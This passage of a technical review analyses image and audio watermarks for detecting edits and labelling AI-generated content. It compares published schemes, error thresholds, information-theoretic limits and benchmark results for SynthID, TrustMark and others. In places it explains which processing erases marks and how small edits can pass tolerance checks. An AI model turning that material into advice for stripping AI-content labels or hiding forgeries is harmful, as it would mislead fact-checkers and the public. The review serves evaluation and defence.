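The watermark encodes the average brightness of each 8 by 8 block. The software divides the brightness scale into 16 intervals and gives each a 4-bit code, arranged so that neighbouring intervals differ in only one bit. If recompression raises a block's average from 127 to 128, its code changes from 0100 to 1100, and the other three bits still match. The software hides three copies of each bit in a different part of the picture. It computes seven features from the pattern of mismatches between and within these copies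 and uses them to choose a group.

Hosseini and Mahdavi report 97.97% accuracy. This overall figure doesn't show how many pictures in the "unintentionally modified" group the software called tampered, which is the more relevant measure for false tamper alarms. Such errors could make up most of the remaining 2% or none of it.

Zhuvikin and colleagues kept a yes-or-no verdict but combined it with a digital signature. Their software measures edge strength, averages it over areas of 16 by 16 pixels, and rounds each average to one of a set of levels. It then signs a hash of the levels. A change to a single level would normally make the signature check fail, so the software also hides three helper bits per area, which let the verifier restore the original level if compression has moved it to a neighbouring one. A shift of two levels in any area still makes the check fail.

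This makes the spacing of the levels critical. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 areas. If compression had a one in 10,000 chance of moving each area by two levels, independently of the others, about 10% of unedited pictures would fail. Wider spacing prevents this but lets larger edits go undetected, and Zhuvikin and colleagues measured both effects. They report that the scheme tolerates JPEG at a compression ratio of 30% and detects at least 95% of altered squares measuring 8 by 8 pixels or more. However, those squares contained random noise, which changes edge strength far more than careful retouching would.

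They also argue that missed edits matter more than false alarms, since a false alarm after compression "can easily be recognized". This may be true in a police archive, where someone can compare the file with the original, but a reader who has only a forwarded copy can't tell a false alarm from a correct one.

### Training networks to find edits

Newer schemes use neural networks that learn what to hide. An encoder network adds a faint pattern to a picture, a simulation damages the result as compression or noise would, and a decoder network tries to recover the pattern. Training adjusts both networks together over many pictures until the pattern is hard to see and easy to recover. To locate edits, these schemes hide a pattern that is itself a picture, so damage to one part of the photograph shows up in the same part of the recovered pattern.

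*EditGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this approach without training the networks on edited pictures. The encoder learned to hide one photograph inside another under simulated JPEG compression and two kinds of noise. Training penalised visible differences between the marked and original pictures, and errors in the recovered hidden photographs. The hidden photograph turned out to be naturally fragile and local, so changing a few pixels of the marked picture damaged roughly the same pixels of the recovered one.

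In use, EditGuard hides a plain blue image and, separately, a robust 64-bit copyright mark. The verifier recovers the blue image and marks every pixel that deviates from the expected blue by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then combines the two signals:

| Copyright mark | Blue image | EditGuard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't match | Any result | Unregistered picture, or extremely severe changes |
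| Matches | Damaged areas | Tampered, unfit as evidence |
| Matches | Intact | Untampered and trustworthy |

A false tamper alarm falls in the middle row. The copyright mark is much tougher than the blue image, so processing that destroys the blue image but not the copyright mark will look like an edit.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive image manipulation detection via deep semi-fragile watermark*, included edits in training, though not of any particular kind. They observed that benign processing usually changes the whole picture while tampering usually changes part of it, so their simulation applies a global distortion and also alters a random region. The decoder's target is the secret image with that region blanked out, which trains it to recover the secret only where the picture hasn't been tampered with.

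Zhao and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an edited pixel gets a higher tampering score than an untouched one. An AUC of 0.5 is equal to guessing. After JPEG compression at quality 70, the AUC was 0.611 for networks trained without simulated damage and 0.965 for networks trained with both kinds of simulated damage.

Treating global changes as benign and local changes as deceptive is a reasonable approximation, but it has exceptions. Some platforms apply content-dependent enhancement before compressing, which changes some parts of a picture more than others, and a deceptive edit can alter the whole picture, such as relighting a scene so that day looks like night.

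EditGuard's weakness was its subtraction rule, which treats any deviation from blue as an edit. *OmniGuard* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a paper with the same lead author, acknowledges that severe processing can leave artefacts in untouched areas, which the rule may then report as tampered. OmniGuard replaces subtraction with an additional network that examines the recovered pattern and the received picture together. The team trained this network on 20,000 examples with known edits to distinguish editing damage from processing damage. Removing the received picture from its input lowered the localisation score by 0.056, which suggests that the two often can't be told apart from the pattern alone.

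When a generative model redraws the whole picture, OmniGuard tends to mark everything as tampered, which its designers regard as correct. A platform that runs its own AI enhancement on uploads, as YouTube has done with some Shorts, might well trigger the same response.

### What the localisation scores leave out

Papers on most of these systems report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. The scores below all come from edited pictures.

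| System | Measure | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditGuard, Zhang and colleagues | F1 | 0.966 | 0.920 (JPEG, quality 70) |
| EditGuard, as tested for OmniGuard | F1 | 0.951 | 0.740 (one random distortion) |
| OmniGuard, Zhang and colleagues | F1 | 0.961 | 0.947 (one random distortion) |
| Zhao and colleagues | AUC | 0.979 | 0.965 (JPEG, quality 70), 0.734 (blur) |

EditGuard's performance fell slightly in its designers' own test but sharply in the later one, most likely because the later test used different distortions. EditGuard's training covered JPEG compression and two kinds of noise, and the later test added changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, as well as scattered black and white pixels. A learned watermark tolerates the kinds of processing simulated in its training, but its tolerance for other kinds is hard to predict.

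For someone worried about false alarms, the F1 score has a more basic problem. It can't be calculated in any useful way for an unedited picture, which has no edited pixels to find, and on edited pictures it combines missed edits with false alarms. For example, if an edit covers a fifth of a picture, an F1 score of 0.92 could mean that the system missed some edited pixels but flagged no untouched ones, or that it found every edited pixel but also flagged about 4% of the untouched area. With a score of 0.74, it could have flagged up to about 18% of the untouched area.

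The main texts of the EditGuard and OmniGuard papers don't report how often the systems flag an unedited picture, with or without processing. Zhao and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of untouched pixels wrongly flagged in edited but otherwise unprocessed pictures. Their system flagged 1.2% to 1.8% of these pixels, compared with roughly 4% to 19% for three detectors that work without a watermark. In a related test, it found 70% to 73% of the edited pixels.

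Even an error rate of 1.5% per pixel amounts to about 5,800 pixels on the 720 by 540 copy that Facebook makes of the photograph. A verifier that called a picture tampered because of any flagged pixel would reject nearly everything. Zhao and colleagues instead required at least 10% of the pixels to be flagged, in a test where the edits covered 30% of each picture. The system then separated edited from unedited pictures fairly well, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94. But the rule would miss a changed number plate or a swapped face in a crowd, since these occupy far less than a tenth of most photographs.

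Zhao and colleagues report only the AUC for images that have been JPEG-compressed, blurred or cropped. The AUC can miss a rise in false alarms because it depends only on how the pixels rank against each other. If compression raised every pixel's tampering score by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change, but many more untouched pixels would cross a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 their system uses. When they compared training methods, they did find that networks trained only with global distortions produced many false alarms.

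### Shrinking, blurring and real uploads

Learned watermarks seem to handle moderate-quality compression better than shrinking, which acts much like blur. Blur damages these systems badly, and Zhao and colleagues found that performance fell almost linearly as blur increased. *VeriOrigin* (2026), which locates edits and also aims to restore the original picture, had an F1 score of 0.986 on clean pictures. The score fell to 0.968 after a blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, 0.857 at 1.0 pixel and 0.421 at 1.5 pixels. Added noise hardly affected it.

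A plausible cause of this pattern is that blurring and shrinking remove fine detail first. Zhao and colleagues analysed the frequencies in their marked pictures and found that the watermark sits mostly in this detail, which keeps it invisible. Their abstract lists scaling among the operations that the watermark withstands, but their robustness test covers only blur, JPEG compression, cropping, flipping and colour adjustment.

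*StableGuard* (2025), which marks pictures as a diffusion model generates them, offers another explanation for why locating an edit is harder than reading a mark. A verifier can read an origin mark from evidence spread over the whole picture, so damage in some places does little harm. To locate an edit, it has to judge each small area separately, using local evidence that compression and resampling disturb. In tests with aggressive compression and severe downsampling, the accuracy of the origin mark stayed high while localisation declined moderately.

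A system that hides its mark at a coarser level may cope better with resizing. *TAG-WM* (2025) works with the compact internal version of a picture that a diffusion model uses, which is eight times smaller in each direction. In its tests, shrinking a picture and restoring it to its original size made little difference until the picture was down to about a tenth of its width, although blurring still hurt considerably. This is encouraging for the AI image, which Facebook cuts to 70% of its width, but less useful for the camera photograph, because the mark is added during generation. Platforms also don't restore pictures to their original size, as the test did.

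These experiments simulate processing, usually one operation at a time. *TAG-WM* applied a single distortion to each test picture, as did the main comparison for OmniGuard, whereas the photograph in the Facebook and Telegram example goes through several operations in a row. StableGuard's "real-world" test also used simulated operations, and the main experiments on EditGuard, OmniGuard and the system of Zhao and colleagues did not send images through an actual platform.

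The missing false-alarm rate would not be difficult to measure. Dell'Anna and colleagues have already sent 60,000 pictures through each of three platforms to test forensic detectors. Someone could mark a similar number of unedited photographs, upload and download them, and count how many the verifier flags as tampered at the threshold its designers recommend. Until someone does this, an edit map from a learned watermark is stronger evidence for a file known to have had only mild processing than for a picture saved from social media.

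## Why tolerance for processing costs sensitivity to edits

Every check that tolerates processing needs a threshold, and setting it to give fewer false alarms means missing more edits. Any false alarm rate measured for EditGuard or OmniGuard would therefore hold only at the threshold used in the test.

Suppose a scheme hides 16 bits in each small area of a picture, and the verifier counts how many come back wrong. Recompression flips each bit with a 10% chance, independently of the others, while pasting in other content turns each bit into a coin toss. An unedited area then has 1.6 wrong bits on average and an edited one has 8. But both counts vary, and an area with five wrong bits could be either. The verifier needs a cut-off:

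| Wrong bits needed to flag an area | False alarms if compression flips 10% of bits | False alarms if compression flips 20% of bits | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.33% | 8.2% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 0.7% | 40% |

A designer who expects mild compression might choose a cut-off of 6, which wrongly flags about one unedited area in 300. If a platform compresses more harshly than expected, the rate rises to one in 12. Raising the cut-off to 8 brings false alarms back below 1%, but the verifier then misses two edits in five. Lin and Chang's tolerance margin works the same way, and Maeno and colleagues suggest that accepting a few false alarms may be worthwhile in practice. Studies that compare schemes therefore need to measure both rates. *Comparative evaluation of semifragile watermarking algorithms* (Ekici, Sankur and colleagues, 2004)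 measured missed forgeries and false alarms after harmless processing for eight schemes.

Reducing both false alarms and missed edits requires separating the distributions of wrong-bit counts for processed and edited areas. Pooling 64 bits from an area four times as large separates them. With a cut-off of 22 wrong bits, both error rates are about half a percent even when compression flips 20% of the bits. However, the verifier can no longer judge smaller areas separately.

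A designer can also make the mark stronger, but this changes the picture more visibly. Qi and Xin (2015), in *A singular-value-based semi-fragile watermarking scheme*, store each bit by moving a coefficient to an even or odd multiple of a step, so the bit survives any shift smaller than half a step. Increasing the step from 11 to 17, the smallest and largest they use, raises this tolerance by 55% but multiplies the squared change to the picture by 2.4. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about learned watermarks, reporting that only stronger embedding helps against compression.

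### The limit on any scheme

In *Authentication with Distortion Criteria* (2005), Martinian, Wornell and Chen derived a limit on how weak the mark can be, which applies to every scheme of a certain kind. In their model, the designer specifies a "reference channel", a random process that describes the changes the check should accept, and does not try to predict what an attacker might do. If a file's changes are consistent with this channel, the decoder must return a version of the original that is free of the editor's influence. Otherwise it must declare failure.

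Two quantities measure the cost. The encoding distortion is how much the marking changes the original, and the reconstruction distortion is how far the decoder's version is from the original. The scheme hides a description of the original in the content itself. If S is the original, U the description and Y the file that arrives, the central condition is

I(U;Y) ≥ I(S;U),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The processed file must reveal at least as much about the description as the description reveals about the original.

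The simplest example from Martinian and colleagues uses a string of random bits and a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p. Both distortions can then equal p, which is the point (p, p). With p = 0.2 and 1,000 bits, the encoder changes about 200 bits, and the platform then flips about 200 bits of the encoder's version. The decoder undoes all of the platform's flips and returns the encoder's version, which still differs from the original in about 200 places.

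A description that agrees with the original on 80% of the bits must carry at least 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits of information per bit of content, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is also the most a channel that flips 20% of the bits can carry. If the channel flips a fraction p of the bits, at least that fraction of the reconstructed bits will be wrong, however much distortion the encoder adds. If the encoder adds none, the decoder can only guess.

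If nobody needed authentication, the encoder could leave the content unchanged and the recipient would tolerate the platform's 200 flips. The encoder's 200 changes are therefore needed only for authentication. At p = 0 the encoder changes nothing, and the scheme becomes an ordinary digital signature, which accepts no processing.

For images, the nearest equivalent is a model with continuous values and random noise. When the noise is small compared with the picture's own variation, both distortions can come close to the noise level. A mark that allows a good reconstruction after processing therefore has to change the picture roughly as much as the processing does. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured typical changes of 3.0 to 4.2 brightness levels on X, Telegram and Facebook. Qi and Xin's mark changes a pixel by about 2 levels, and *VeriOrigin*'s mark changes it by about 6.

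Most semi-fragile watermarks accept a coarser reconstruction in exchange for a fainter mark. They hide the order of some coefficients, or average brightness, instead of a whole picture. Another common approach is to hide a compressed copy of the picture inside itself, but Martinian and colleagues found this very inefficient when processing is mild. If the mark is as strong as the noise, the hidden copy's squared error is half the picture's variance, while the best possible scheme reduces the error to about the noise level.

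These results assume idealised content with independent samples, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other. Martinian and colleagues expect similar results for richer models, and note that a scheme can sometimes do better by exploiting these correlations. The model's channel changes each sample separately and is known to everyone, whereas JPEG rounds whole blocks and platforms' settings are mostly unknown. Resizing doesn't fit the model because the received picture no longer has one value for each original value. The limits also apply to very long signals, and the main analysis assumes that the encoder and decoder share a secret key. The calculation is therefore a guide to the trade-offs of a tolerant mark, and doesn't predict how any particular system will perform.

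### Small edits that change the meaning

Suppose someone changes one digit of a number plate in the 720 by 540 copy that Facebook makes, repainting 80 pixels and shifting each by 150 levels. The squared differences add up to 1.8 million. Those from Facebook's own processing, at 4.2 levels per pixel, add up to about 6.9 million without changing what the picture shows. A verifier that relied on this total and accepted Facebook copies would accept the altered plate too.

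Martinian and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of checks that measure damage and accept anything below a limit. If the measure doesn't match the meaning, an editor can look for changes that matter to people but barely change the measurement. They think some mismatch is unavoidable, because accurate models of meaning are too complex to learn well. In their own design, a poor measure lowers quality but doesn't let a forgery through, because the reference channel alone determines what the decoder accepts.

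Their decoder would probably still return the authentic version of the altered plate, because the change is small enough to fall within the tolerance. The recipient could then compare the two pictures and see the changed digit, but only if the reconstruction is sharp enough to read.

### Thousands of tests in one picture

Checking small blocks separately makes the altered digit much easier to find, because the damage is concentrated in a few of them. But each block adds another chance of a false alarm. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 4,096 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If the verifier wrongly flags one unedited block in 10,000, and errors in different blocks are independent, about 34% of unedited pictures will have at least one flagged block (1 − 0.9999^4096). At the same rate, a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph, which has 187,500 blocks, would average about 19 false alarms.

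To keep false alarms to one unedited picture in 1,000, the verifier can wrongly flag only about 2.4 blocks in 10 million. (The share of alarms that are correct still depends on how common edited pictures are.) If the scores of unedited blocks are normally distributed, the threshold has to rise from 3.7 to 5.0 standard deviations above their average. An edit that raises a block's score by 5 standard deviations would then be missed in that block about half the time, up from 10%.

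A false alarm rate this low is also hard to verify. Maeno and colleagues used six pictures, but a tester would need about 3,000 unedited pictures with no alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Errors in real blocks aren't independent, because compression does more damage around edges and in textured areas. Maeno and colleagues mention an earlier scheme by Lin and Delp that assumes smooth content and so tends to raise false alarms near edges. When errors cluster, fewer pictures have any false alarm, but those that do tend to have several side by side. The limit of 2.4 in 10 million still keeps the picture-level rate within about one in 1,000, and is stricter than it needs to be.

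### Requiring clusters

An edit usually damages neighbouring blocks, while compression errors are more scattered, so the verifier can ignore isolated errors. If it raises an alarm only when all four blocks in a two-by-two group exceed the threshold, and block errors are independent, it can flag 2.2% of unedited blocks and still keep false alarms to one picture in 1,000. That is about 90,000 times the rate allowed when a single block can raise the alarm. The verifier would almost always detect an edit as strong as the one above if it covered all four blocks, but it would miss an edit that touched only one.

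Qi and Xin use a more elaborate version. Their software hides one bit in every 4 by 4 block and marks the blocks whose bits come back wrong. Its clustering score is the share of these blocks that have at least five wrong blocks among their eight neighbours. A score of about 0.61 or more counts as tampering. The table shows their results for one standard test picture, with the unedited copy first and the edited copy second:

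| JPEG quality | Wrong bits | Clustering score | Average cluster size, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compressed | 0% / 2% | 0 / 0.79 | 0 / 98 |
| 80 | 11% / 13% | 0.10 / 0.71 | 0 / 81 |
| 70 | 16% / 17% | 0.06 / 0.16 | 1.3 / 18 |
| 50 | 26% / 27% | 0.17 / 0.21 | 2.9 / 10 |

The share of wrong bits can't distinguish editing from compression, since an unedited copy at quality 80 has five times as many wrong bits as an edited, uncompressed picture. The clustering score separates the two down to quality 80 but fails at 70, because scattered errors from compression outnumber those from the edit. The software then compares cluster size, which still differs, and finally discards errors far from the largest cluster and recalculates the score. With these extra steps, it classified all eight copies correctly.

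Qi and Xin also tested 200 unedited pictures, and the average scores did not cross the tampering threshold at JPEG qualities of 20 and above. Individual pictures could still have crossed it, so the averages don't give a false alarm rate. The smallest area the scheme can judge also grows from 4 by 4 pixels to 12 by 12. A platform's enhancement filters can produce clusters too.

### Matching the threshold to the compression

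In the 16-bit example, a cut-off of 6 is reasonable for mild compression and 8 for harsh compression. A fixed cut-off has to allow for harsh compression, so it misses edits in mildly processed pictures. Zhao, Ho and Shi (2010), in *Image forensics using generalised Benford's Law for improving image authentication detection rates*, proposed estimating the JPEG quality first and setting the cut-off to match.

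Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many large collections. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The coefficients in JPEG images follow a modified version of this law that depends on the quality factor, so software can estimate the quality factor from the digits. Zhao, Ho and Shi's method did this with about 99% average accuracy for quality factors from 95 to 65, with 5%, 20% or 30% of the pixels tampered with.

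That figure measures only the quality estimate, not the false alarms that remain after the adjustment. The tested range includes the 87 that X uses and Telegram's 85, but not Facebook's lowest setting of 61. The photograph in the running example is an even harder case, because Facebook shrinks and compresses it before Telegram saves it again at 85. An estimate of 85 would correctly describe the last save but understate the total damage, so the verifier would set its threshold too low.

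A JPEG file also contains its own quantisation table, so the verifier can often read the quality of the last save directly. The estimate is more useful when someone has converted the picture to another format.

Adapting the threshold doesn't restore the sensitivity lost to harsh compression. At a cut-off of 8, the verifier in the example still misses 40% of edits. Somebody who edits a picture and saves it at low quality would also get the more lenient threshold.

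### Leaving some files undecided

The verifier can return no verdict when the damage is too heavy. In the 16-bit example, it could call an area intact if at most four bits are wrong, tampered if eight or more are wrong, and undecided otherwise. If compression flips 20% of the bits, this rule wrongly flags 0.7% of unedited areas and passes 3.8% of edited ones as intact, but 19% of unedited areas and 36% of edited ones get no verdict.

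*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an "unverified" verdict of this kind in a watermark for AI-generated images. The generator hides a 128-bit summary of the picture's content, protected by an error-correcting code that returns either the exact summary or a failure. If the summary is readable but doesn't match the picture, the detector reports a forgery. If it is unreadable, a further test looks for signs that a forger replaced it, and a genuine picture that has only been heavily processed is reported as unverified.

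The matching threshold was set so that 99.5% of unprocessed genuine images with a readable summary would pass, and it stayed the same for all types of processing. The detector accepted at least 99% of genuine images. A rival detector that looks for forgery separately from the watermark falsely flagged 97% to 98% of blurred genuine images. Depending on the underlying watermark, the summary was unreadable in 0.1% to 3% of genuine images whose watermark was still detectable.

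Wang and colleagues' scheme is designed to catch forgers who copy a watermark onto a different picture, which is easier to detect than a local edit. Its summary describes the picture as a whole, and even unrelated pictures matched 1.4% of the time. The detector would therefore probably accept a picture in which someone had changed one digit of a number plate.

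## Robust watermarks that mark AI output

The method in *Reject and Report* can compare a picture with its hidden summary only while the watermark carrying that summary is readable, and any other label for AI output embedded in the pixels must also stay readable to work. A robust watermark is designed to remain readable after edits, so it is useful only for checking an image's origin. It is probably the only label left on the AI image that went through Facebook and Telegram, because platforms usually delete metadata.

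Ordinary file processing mainly harms these marks by erasing them and hardly ever creates one, since recompressing an unmarked photograph doesn't write a particular company's secret pattern into it. False AI attributions still happen, but they depend mostly on the rule for when a partial pattern counts as a match, and different rules can give very different results on the same bits.

### Writing and reading a hidden message

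Recent image watermarks mostly use an encoder and a decoder network, as the learned semi-fragile schemes do, but they hide a message (of 100 bits, for example) instead of a pattern that shows where edits are. The decoder returns one number per bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. It does this even for an unmarked image, so a detector must compare the bits with a known message to tell whether the image is marked.

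SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, follows this design. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write the training goal for detecting the mark as

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a randomly chosen transformation such as compression or a small rotation. The loss ℓ is large when the decoder is wrong, and E averages it over pictures and transformations. The first term penalises lost signals. The second penalises false AI attributions for unmarked pictures after the same processing, so the training examples include recompressed ordinary photographs. The condition keeps the marked picture within a distance ε of the original.

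Google adds its SynthID mark to finished pictures instead of building it into the generator. This lowers quality slightly, but one decoder can work for every image model the company releases. The decoder also has a separate output that indicates if the image is marked. Many published watermarks lack this output, so software has to infer whether a mark is present from the message bits.

### How many bits must match

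The 32-bit example earlier treated an unmarked picture's bits as coin tosses and required 30 of them to match the expected message. For a message of n bits and a threshold of k matches, the probability that an unmarked picture passes by luck is

P(k, n) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. Under the same limit of one in a million, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 74 matches for 100 bits, which an unmarked picture reaches about 8 times in 10 million.

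A 100-bit message can survive much more damage than a 32-bit one because the verifier tolerates 26 wrong bits. If recompression flips each bit independently with a 10% chance, about one in 800,000 pictures carrying 100 bits fails the test, compared with 63% of pictures carrying 32 bits. The failure rate for 100-bit messages rises to about 6% at a flip rate of 20%, and to nearly 80% at 30%.

With 256 bits, 167 matches (65%) are enough to keep the chance of a false match below one in a million. Sixteen bits are too few, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 times, or about 15 in a million. Some audio watermarks have 16-bit messages, so their users have to rely on a separate detection score.

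The formula is reliable only if the bits are fair and independent. Gowal and colleagues reject that assumption for SynthID, citing earlier evidence that a decoder's bits on unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin tosses. Even a modest bias would have a large effect. If each bit of an unmarked picture agreed with the expected message 60% of the time, about one picture in 400 would reach 74 matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues plotted the matches for one watermark, PixelSeal, and the counts closely followed the coin-toss curve. They note that this is consistent with the assumption but can't prove it.

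The formula also applies only when a file is tested against one expected message. A company might give every customer or asset its own message and test a suspicious file against all of them. With N messages, the probability of an accidental match can rise to N in a million, or 1% for 10,000 messages.

### What 14 kinds of processing did to the marks

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for the company Original Pictures Technologies, designed their October 2026 benchmark around what a commercial provenance service could deploy, so their rankings leave out watermarks without an open licence. The benchmark does not include SynthID, which Google offers only through partnerships.

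The test covered 25 configurations, each a published image watermark at a particular strength, on 85 photographs. Each marked photograph went through 14 transformations, one at a time: JPEG at four qualities, WebP at two, shrinking to three-quarters and to half size, three sizes of crop, a blur, and a lighter and a darker copy. Eighteen of the 25 configurations qualified for the ranking by keeping at least 95% of their bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, both overall and on the most difficult group of photographs.

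| Watermark | Matches needed | Bits correct after JPEG 75 | Pictures that pass the matching test | Pictures whose whole message is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal (strength 0.15) | 167 of 256 | 98.8% | 100% | 31.8% |
| Video Seal | 167 of 256 | 99.7% | 100% | 65.9% |
| TrustMark-Q | 74 of 100 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| WAM | 30 of 32 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| DWT-DCT | 51 of 64 | 51.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

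DWT-DCT, an older method without neural networks, is no better than guessing after one ordinary JPEG save. The other watermarks survive, but the share of correct bits does not reliably predict what a verifier will conclude. WAM keeps a larger share than PixelSeal but fails on more pictures, because three wrong bits are enough to make its 32-bit message fail. At its weakest setting, PixelSeal kept 90.7% of its bits and missed the qualifying threshold, yet 98.8% of its pictures passed the matching test.

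The last column matters when nobody knows the message in advance, as when a watermark holds an identifier for finding a lost manifest. In that case, PixelSeal's message is read incorrectly in two out of three pictures. TrustMark does better because it includes an error-correcting code, extra bits that let software repair a few mistakes.

Cropping did much more damage than compression. Cropping to the central half of each side reduced every version of TrustMark and Video Seal to about 50% correct bits, the rate expected from guessing. PixelSeal still decoded 82.6% of bits correctly, well above the 65% it needs, and WAM decoded 96.4%. A milder crop, to 70% of each side, reduced TrustMark to 59.8%. WAM's decoder estimates whether each pixel carries the mark, which helps it find what remains. Cropping, unlike shrinking, changes the pattern's position relative to the edges, so a decoder that looks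 for it at fixed positions in the frame will probably fail.

The AI image in the running example would therefore have a good chance of keeping its watermark. Facebook shrinks it to 70% of its width, and all 18 qualifying configurations survived shrinking to half size and JPEG compression at quality 60 and 50. But the benchmark applied these steps separately, and Facebook and Telegram apply them one after another. An app that crops pictures to fit a frame would be more likely to destroy a TrustMark label than either platform's compression. The test pictures were also camera photographs, whereas AI generators produce many logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images, which Gowal and colleagues found harder to mark well.

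### A detector that fires on ordinary photographs

TrustMark's own detector needs no expected message and reports a watermark if it finds any valid message in the decoded bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran it on untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped copies of the 85 photographs, none of which had been watermarked. The detector reported a watermark in at least one copy of 5.9% to 15.3% of the photographs, depending on the version of TrustMark. When they instead required at least 74 of the same 100 decoded bits to match an expected message, none of the roughly 17,000 comparisons per version passed, and the closest matched 71 bits.

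TrustMark's error-correcting code causes its decoder to accept some random strings as valid watermarks. In the tested mode, the watermark's 100 bits consist of a 61-bit message, 35 check bits and 4 version bits. Only one in 2³⁵ strings, about one in 34 billion, has exactly the right check bits. But the decoder also accepts any string within a few errors of a valid one, because it is designed to repair damage. If it repairs up to five errors, it accepts about 65 million strings for each valid one, or around 0.19% of random strings.

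The measured rate was 2.1% to 4.4% per copy, more than ten times the expected rate. This may be because the version bits can point to other formats that have fewer check bits and so accept more random strings. Unmarked photographs may also yield bits that aren't random. Either way, software that reports a watermark whenever the repair succeeds will raise false alarms.

TrustMark-Q's detector fired 9 times in all, on 8 different photographs, so a photograph that set it off in one copy usually didn't in the other three. Recompression changes the bits, which gives each copy another chance of an accidental hit. Someone who runs the detector on every version of a popular picture will eventually get a false detection. A real watermark should yield the same message from most copies, at least the uncropped ones.

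The matching test produced no false positives, and Kazempourradi and colleagues count this as 85 trials because the four copies of each photograph aren't independent. With no false positives in n trials, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the false positive rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 4.2% for 85 photographs. Bringing it below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 photographs without a false positive. (The earlier figure of about 3,000 for edit checks uses a one-sided version of the same calculation.) The rate of one in a million therefore comes from the coin-toss formula, and the photographs show only that the true rate isn't large.

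### Sound, video and different processors

Resampling audio can remove a watermark, much as cropping an image can. AudioSeal, a speech watermark, has a base model and a streaming model, and both kept more than 99% of their bits after MP3 compression. After the audio was resampled to 8 kHz and back, the base model still kept 99.9%, but the streaming model kept only 50.5%. An 8 kHz recording, typical of telephone calls, can't hold sounds above 4 kHz, and the streaming model puts most of its mark between about 4 and 6 kHz. A voice clone marked by the streaming model would therefore lose its label when played over the phone, even if nobody tried to remove it.

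AudioSeal's messages have 16 bits, so the matching test can't be used. Its detector flagged none of 46 unmarked clips, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 7.7%. The detector for Perth, a watermark that carries no message, flagged two of the 46.

Strengthening a watermark, the usual remedy, can make it less reliable in video. Raising Video Seal's strength from 0.4 to 1.1 lowered the share of bits decoded correctly after ordinary H.264 compression from 100% to 95.4%. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that the codec degrades such a strong pattern and that the decoder wasn't trained on patterns that strong. They tested six short clips, too few for firm conclusions about which video watermark is best.

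The same video file can also give different bits on different computers. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded 12 videos and one image on a server with an AMD processor and on an Apple laptop with an ARM processor, and one or two of the 256 bits differed in two of the videos. The differences came from the software library that converts the codec's separate brightness and colour values to red, green and blue, not from the networks. The library gave slightly different results on the two machines, even though both ran the same version. When both computers started from the same converted frames, their results agreed almost exactly.

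A difference of two bits out of 256 hardly affects a test that needs 167 matches, but it does change an identifier that someone has to read exactly. Two fact-checkers with a borderline file could also reach opposite verdicts. The researchers recommend a conversion routine that gives identical results on every machine.

### SynthID's published error rates

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the variant that Google's partners can use, on 10,000 photographs. It hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The 30 transformations in the test included flips, small rotations, photo filters, overlaid text and combinations of several changes. They set each watermark's threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false detection, averaged over the harshest version of every transformation. The table gives the share of marked pictures detected at that threshold for each watermark.

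| Watermark | All transformations, random strength | Changes of geometry, random strength | Combinations, harshest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.98% | 98.1% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 84.3% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 40.9% | 21.5% |

The middle column agrees with the other benchmark, which also found a collapse under cropping. SynthID's figures are impressive, but Google DeepMind chose the transformations and ran the test, and the rival networks had been trained for a narrower range of damage. The SynthID-O test also used a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher than one in a million. Google's products may use a different rate.

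The separate presence output seems to help. When Gowal and colleagues ignored it and counted matching message bits instead, detection under the harshest combinations fell from 98% to about 92%.

Google's method for setting thresholds avoids the coin-toss formula. The software keeps the scores of n unmarked pictures. For a new picture it computes

p = (1 + number of those pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

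If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A verifier who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would report a watermark. The software can also compute a second p-value against marked pictures and return no verdict if the two together are inconclusive.

With a collection of n unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so claiming a false alarm rate of one in a million requires about a million unmarked pictures. The guarantee holds only if the new picture resembles those in the collection, so Gowal and colleagues suggest adding transformed copies, which weakens the guarantee somewhat.

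### The app around the detector

Laboratory tests measure a watermark decoder directly, but the public uses it through an app. Google directs people to its Gemini chatbot to check for SynthID marks. In spring 2026 Google said that people had created more than 100 billion images and videos with its AI tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026).

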